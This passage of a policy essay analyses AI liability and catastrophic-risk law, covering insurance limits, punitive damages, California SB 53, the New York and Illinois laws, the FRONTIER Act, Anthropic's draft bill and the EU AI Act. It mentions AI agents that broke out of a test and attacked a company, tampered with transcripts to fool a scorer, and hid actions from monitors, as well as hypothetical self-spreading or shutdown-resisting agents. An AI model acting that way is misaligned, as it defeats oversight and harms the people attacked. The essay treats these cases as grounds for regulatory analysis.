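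The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Liability would still have required fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal covered any damage that national law recognises, so companies and victims of discrimination could have used it. The Commission said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Companies such as the trucking firm must therefore rely on each country's rules on fault.

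### When the harm is larger than the company

All these rules assume that the defendant can pay. Consider a company worth $1 trillion that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm, well over half of what the United States produces in a year. The expected harm is $20 billion a year. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion a year, or 5% of the expected harm.

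| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm per year | Most the company can expect to pay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | 5% |
| $200 trillion | $200 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |

The share of the expected harm that a company faces depends only on the company's worth and the size of the harm, because the probability cancels out. Better estimates of the probability therefore wouldn't close the gap. Moving from negligence to strict liability wouldn't close it either, because that changes when the company owes money but not how much it has. The gap is wider for smaller firms. A developer worth $10 billion would face 0.05% of the expected harm in the $20 trillion case, so relying on liability alone favours developers with little to lose.

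The true incentive may be even smaller than 5%, because a disaster of this size would probably destroy most of the company's value anyway, leaving shareholders little more to lose from liability. But executives have other reasons to avoid catastrophe, including their own lives and families. Those reasons apply whatever the company's finances, provided the executives believe the danger is real.

### Making near misses expensive

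The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay, before a disaster happens, for some of the catastrophic risk they take. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the victim could claim punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) in proportion to that risk. The victim would not have to prove malice.

In the example, liability for the catastrophe does not cover $19 billion a year of expected harm. If near misses that reveal the same danger happen once a year, each would need to cost the company $19 billion in punitive damages. If they happen once in ten years, each would need to cost $190 billion. If they are rarer than about once in 53 years, the award would exceed the company's $1 trillion, and the company could not pay it in full. So the proposal depends on there being enough near misses before a catastrophe. People who expect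 a misaligned system to behave well until it can seize control have reason to doubt that there will be.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved losses of $10 million, a ninefold award would be $90 million, less than half of 1% of the $19 billion. The Court also ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include most of the people at risk from a catastrophe.

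Even if the law changed, a jury would need to estimate how close an incident came to a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would have been. Experts disagree about both by factors of thousands. Large awards would also give companies a stronger reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs compulsory reporting, with penalties for concealment that are larger than what a company would save by concealing an incident.

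### Insurance that somebody else has to price

Compulsory insurance would help most with ordinary accidents. The trucking company would be paid even if the shop was bankrupt. An insurer might also charge the shop $2,000 a year for an agent that asks before using an unfamiliar password and $8,000 for one that doesn't. The difference in price would give shops that can't judge a model's safety themselves some idea of which is safer.

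For larger risks, Keith's panel discussed the Price-Anderson Act, the law on insurance for American nuclear power. Each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. But the act also caps the industry's liability at that total, which is 0.08% of $20 trillion, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage above the cap.

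Experts on the panel said that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes so fast, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Insurers depend on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time. If thousands of businesses run agents on the same flawed model, they may all file claims in the same week.

Insurance can't remove the limit either, since insurers can also go bankrupt. A $500 billion policy on top of the company's own $1 trillion would raise its maximum payment from 5% of the harm to 7.5%. No insurer could credibly sell such a policy, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them.

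### Limited liability and approval in advance

An opinion article in Common Dreams, written before Anthropic sold its shares, blames the problem on limited liability, the rule in company law that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The article calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will take care of the harm a company does to others. It argues that this assumption fails for catastrophic or existential harm, which nobody can pay for afterwards, so the privilege loses its justification. Anthropic's warnings to investors may protect it from its own shareholders, but they don't protect the public, who would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

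Abolishing limited liability would not by itself close the gap. Someone with $1,000 of shares in the $1 trillion company would owe $20,000 after the $20 trillion disaster. Millions of pension savers couldn't pay, wealthy investors would sell their shares to people with no assets to seize, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect. The threat might make investors more cautious beforehand, but most shareholders don't know how a model behaves and have little voting power to change it.

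The article instead proposes requiring frontier developers to get a federal licence before they sell shares to the public. Companies that are already listed would need one too. The article cites nuclear power, which Congress opened to private industry in 1954 only under federal licence. The licence for AI developers would require independent evaluation before deployment, as well as insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. Under the licence, an authority could also pause training or deployment regardless of the company's computing contracts.

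Approval in advance can prevent harm that a company couldn't pay for, but only if officials recognise that a model is dangerous. They may fail to do so, and a mistaken refusal would keep useful products from people who need them. Approval before deployment would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose from OpenAI's internal work on its models. The power to pause training partly addresses this problem, if the authority learns of the danger in time.

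The article would also make executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings, and would forbid companies and insurers from paying on their behalf. Personal wealth is tiny compared with $20 trillion, but a prosecutor could act on a false certificate in an ordinary year, without waiting for a disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The prospect of an investigation next year might therefore influence an executive who discounts a remote catastrophe. However, executives might refuse to certify anything, or companies might appoint someone expendable to sign.

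Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Altman personally. According to Dickinson Wright, he wants a court to stop the company developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", which would impose a form of advance approval without new legislation. If he succeeds, a judge would have to decide which third party is qualified and what counts as a guardrail, with no specialist staff or AI safety statute for guidance.

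## How laws and draft bills rank the two concerns

The Florida judge would have no AI safety statute to apply, but California has had one since 1 January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. All three laws address catastrophes, including loss of control, and don't help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. But they work mostly by requiring companies to publish plans, report incidents and answer to an attorney general, all methods that people who put accountability first have asked for. A legislature's priorities are therefore clearer from which harms its law covers, how large those harms must be and who can enforce the law.

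### What the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

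Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. The law lists the subjects the plan must cover but lets each company set its own limits. A company that makes a strict promise and breaks it can therefore owe a penalty for conduct that would be legal at a rival that promised less. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, though victims keep any claims they have under other laws.

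New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cuts the time for reporting an incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

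Illinois kept both concerns in SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, which will begin in 2028.

New York also requires large developers to disclose who owns them. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company need only name owners of 50% or more. On an ordinary reading, Meta wouldn't have to name Zuckerberg, even though he has most of the votes. Investors can find his holdings in other filings, but the new form would be a poor guide to who controls a company.

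### The bills in Washington

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it makes one part of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, a separate bill. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, so smaller firms can spend their time building products.

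The largest developers would have to hire an outside organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to review their safety measures at least every six months. The reviewer would judge whether the measures are adequate as well as whether the company follows its own plan, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little. Measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, so the model passes, but at a 2% chance the expected harm would be $400 billion and the model would fail. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and AlgorithmWatch's objection that such calculations leave out rights applies fully to this test.

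If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require a judge to decide before the government could block a model. The bill became public on 16 October, when Politico reported on it, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws, including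 California's.

A company spokesperson told AFP that the draft also requires tests, public findings, independent evaluation and a "robust security programme" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an interest in having a judge review government orders against developers, because the order in June kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. But people with no stake in the company, such as Thierer, also want limits on what officials can do to a developer. Review by a judge is a reasonable limit if the hearing is quick.

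The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu, sets a much lower threshold. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an AI system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. It could also order one without any casualties if a system resisted shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal that its developer didn't intend. A company that defied an order could owe $20 million a day.

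Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. His plan for public ownership is a separate bill. The prison term puts loss of control first more clearly than any other proposal, since building the system would be a crime even if it harmed nobody. Much would depend on how the law defined superintelligence. If prosecutors could prove it only from what a system had already done, they would probably act too late to prevent harm.

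Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, a month after the elections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had produced no law either. Like the liability bills, any of these bills still pending will lapse on 3 January.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Harm needed | Who can act |
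|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same as California | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | No minimum number of victims | European Commission for models; national authorities for high-risk uses |
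| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Same figures as California, but loss of control is reportable without injury | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Same figures, if the risk is imminent and has one of three sources | Commerce Department, with a judge's approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or certain signs of lost control | Department of Homeland Security |
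| Sanders's ban | Not law | None | Criminal prosecutors |

### Three cases and a casualty threshold

Suppose a retailer screens applicants with a frontier model that wrongly rejects 20,000 older people, who lose an average of $5,000 in wages. Their combined loss of $100 million is a tenth of the state laws' threshold, but even a $10 billion loss wouldn't bring the case under those laws. Lost wages probably aren't damage to property, and the model hasn't helped to make a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft exclude the case for much the same reasons.

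The AI Kill Switch Act might cover discrimination against applicants, because it counts economic damage of any kind. A shutdown would stop the discrimination but wouldn't compensate the applicants.

The applicants have some protection under other rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that discriminates. California's civil rights rules cover automated hiring tools, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of them. None of these rules requires a minimum number of victims. The places that wrote frontier laws about catastrophe had already addressed hiring separately, so a frontier law alone doesn't show that legislators thought discrimination unimportant.

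If an agent broke out of a test, entered one company's systems and did $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it under the three state laws. They require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only if it reaches the catastrophic level. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tampered with their transcripts, but METR thought they were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the intrusion, the best-known AI incident of the year. Bonta is seeking $2,500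 per violation rather than the $1 million that SB 53 allows, which suggests that his lawsuit relies mainly on a more general law.

The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, but its list of definitions doesn't include the term. The Hugging Face intrusion falls short of the International AI Safety Report's definition but arguably meets the European code's. The AI Kill Switch Act defines the term very broadly but excludes "structured testing", where the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI might say that the exclusion applies, and a regulator could answer that a test stops being structured when hundreds of agents leave it.

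The state laws and the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would not necessarily help the victim, because they require the developer to report to the government but not to notify the company its agent attacked. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California's government within three days, the Australian government might still not have learned of it until September.

**A self-spreading agent.** Suppose an agent copies itself onto strangers' computers. It has done $5 million of damage by the time its developer notices, and the damage doubles every day, passing $1 billion on the eighth day. If nobody has been hurt and the agent hasn't deceived its developer, SB 53 requires no report until the damage passes $1 billion, and then gives the developer 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report within 72 hours of noticing, by which time the damage would have reached $40 million.

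The state laws require large developers to plan for such an agent, because they define catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm that hasn't happened yet. But they contain no emergency power to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have that power and could use it on the first day if it judged that a catastrophe was imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first, and if that took two days, the damage would quadruple. Neither order would stop copies already running on other people's machines. A power to shut down models is most useful before one escapes, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

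| | Biased hiring system | Agent that breaches one company | Self-spreading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Not covered | Usually not reportable | Developer must plan for it, but may not have to report it until very late |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Reportable if it counts as loss of control | Reportable within 72 hours; Commerce could suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Not covered | Too small for a suspension | A judge could suspend the model |
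| AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly covered at $100 million | Covered, unless it counts as structured testing | Covered; Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| EU AI Act | Covered from December 2027 | Reportable if the harm to property is serious and the model is on the market | Part of the risks that the largest developers must manage |

### Why Europe delayed one half of its law

The EU AI Act covers both concerns. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and makes providers check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. It also makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the Act, a serious incident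 can be a single death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

The EU has postponed the duties for AI used in hiring and similar areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028. It left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Going by these dates alone, the EU now seems to put frontier risks first.

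When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave a more ordinary reason, that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards are supposed to detail how companies can meet duties such as accuracy and human oversight, and the bodies writing them had missed their deadline. Several countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. General-purpose models had neither problem. The code of practice the Commission organised for them came out in July 2025, only about two months late, and one office in Brussels enforces the rules.

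In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. American developers and the Trump administration disliked the general-purpose rules at least as much. If lobbying alone had caused the delay, the general-purpose rules should have been delayed too. The missing standards better explain why only the high-risk rules were, though the Commission was probably more willing to cite them as a reason because of the lobbying.

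The law's history is also evidence against a deliberate ranking. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on high-risk uses, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Some of the duties that went ahead on time, such as the duty to respect copyright, have little to do with catastrophe.

The EU had alternatives to postponing the rules. The law lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, and companies can meet their duties without a standard, though at greater expense and with less certainty. The EU decided that sparing companies that expense and uncertainty was worth 16 more months without the new protections for job applicants. In practice, this gives discrimination a low priority, even if no official believes it matters less than loss of control. A second postponement after the standards are finished would be much stronger evidence that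 Europe ranks discrimination low on purpose.

### Instruments that serve both concerns

An independent auditor who discovers that nobody has switched on a monitor has found both negligence and a gap in technical control. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor has to assess. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law requires, which mostly means writing a plan and following it. The FRONTIER Act also requires the auditor to judge whether the plan is any good, which is harder.

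Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that laboratories could pay their own evaluators under Anthropic's draft. The objection is fair, but it applies more widely than the article suggests, since Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also let developers pay their auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by letting the government revoke the licence of an organisation that approves badly protected models. However, it also protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Few small firms would take the job without that protection, but it gives auditors less reason to be thorough.

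Incident reports are useful to both camps because the same event can show both that a company was careless and that a model has a dangerous tendency. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in late June that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The reports would also provide incident rates, which might help settle whether better safeguards are enough.

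Whistleblower protection matters most when a company ignores its own staff. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in May, weeks before the first break-in. SB 53 would protect an employee who took such a warning to the attorney general only if her job included managing the risk of critical incidents and she had reasonable cause to believe that the warning showed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer on another team, or someone who found that the company was hiding bias in a product, would have to rely on more general laws. Covering every employee and every serious harm would make this protection useful to people with either concern.

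A power to order shutdowns can stop an agent that is attacking a hospital as well as one that is trying to escape, but it is also the power officials could most easily abuse. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce give written reasons for an order and state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an appeal to a federal court, but the shutdown would continue while the company asked the department to reconsider. Keeping the shutdown in place is probably right for an agent that is spreading itself, but hard on a company that has done nothing wrong.

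### Instruments that set them against each other

Preemption, by which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, brings the two concerns into conflict when Congress addresses one at the expense of the other. If Congress gave the Commerce Department an emergency power over frontier models and, in return, cancelled all state laws on AI, people who fear loss of control might welcome this, but Illinois job applicants would lose their protection against biased software and gain nothing. They would keep that protection if Congress cancelled only state laws on catastrophic risks.

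All three frontier laws let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, if the state has recognised it as at least roughly as strict. Morrison Foerster points out that Illinois would accept a federal system only if it also required independent audits. For incident reports, these provisions address the usual argument for preemption, that companies shouldn't have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Bullock considers another bill stronger than Anthropic's draft, so it is fair to ask whether the draft is strong enough to justify overriding California.

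Secrecy is harder to avoid, because a report that explains how a model helped someone design a pathogen, or how an agent got past a company's defences, could teach others to do the same. So the three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, the first of which is due from California in 2027. But accountability depends on somebody outside the government knowing what happened. A hospital can't sue over an attack if it never learns whose agent was responsible, and voters can't judge a regulator whose files are closed. Customers would also learn little from anonymous summaries about which company to avoid. A law could keep the technical details secret and still require the developer to tell victims promptly and publish its own name, the date and the type of harm.

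High thresholds keep a small agency focused on the worst dangers and spare ordinary companies the paperwork, but they also give the agency no reason to look at a harm that affects 40 people. Thresholds based on company size can miss dangerous developers too. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a laboratory that spent $5 billion on building superintelligence but sold nothing. The laboratory also wouldn't have to publish a safety plan under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because that duty depends on revenue too. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend its models in an emergency.

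A high casualty threshold for reporting doesn't help even people who fear loss of control, because they need to hear about the small escapes that come before a large one. The case for a high threshold is much stronger when the government wants to shut a model down, because thousands of hospitals and businesses may depend on it. A law could require a $10 million break-in to be reported within 72 hours and still reserve shutdowns for dangers a hundred times as large. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, provided that Congress defines loss of control.
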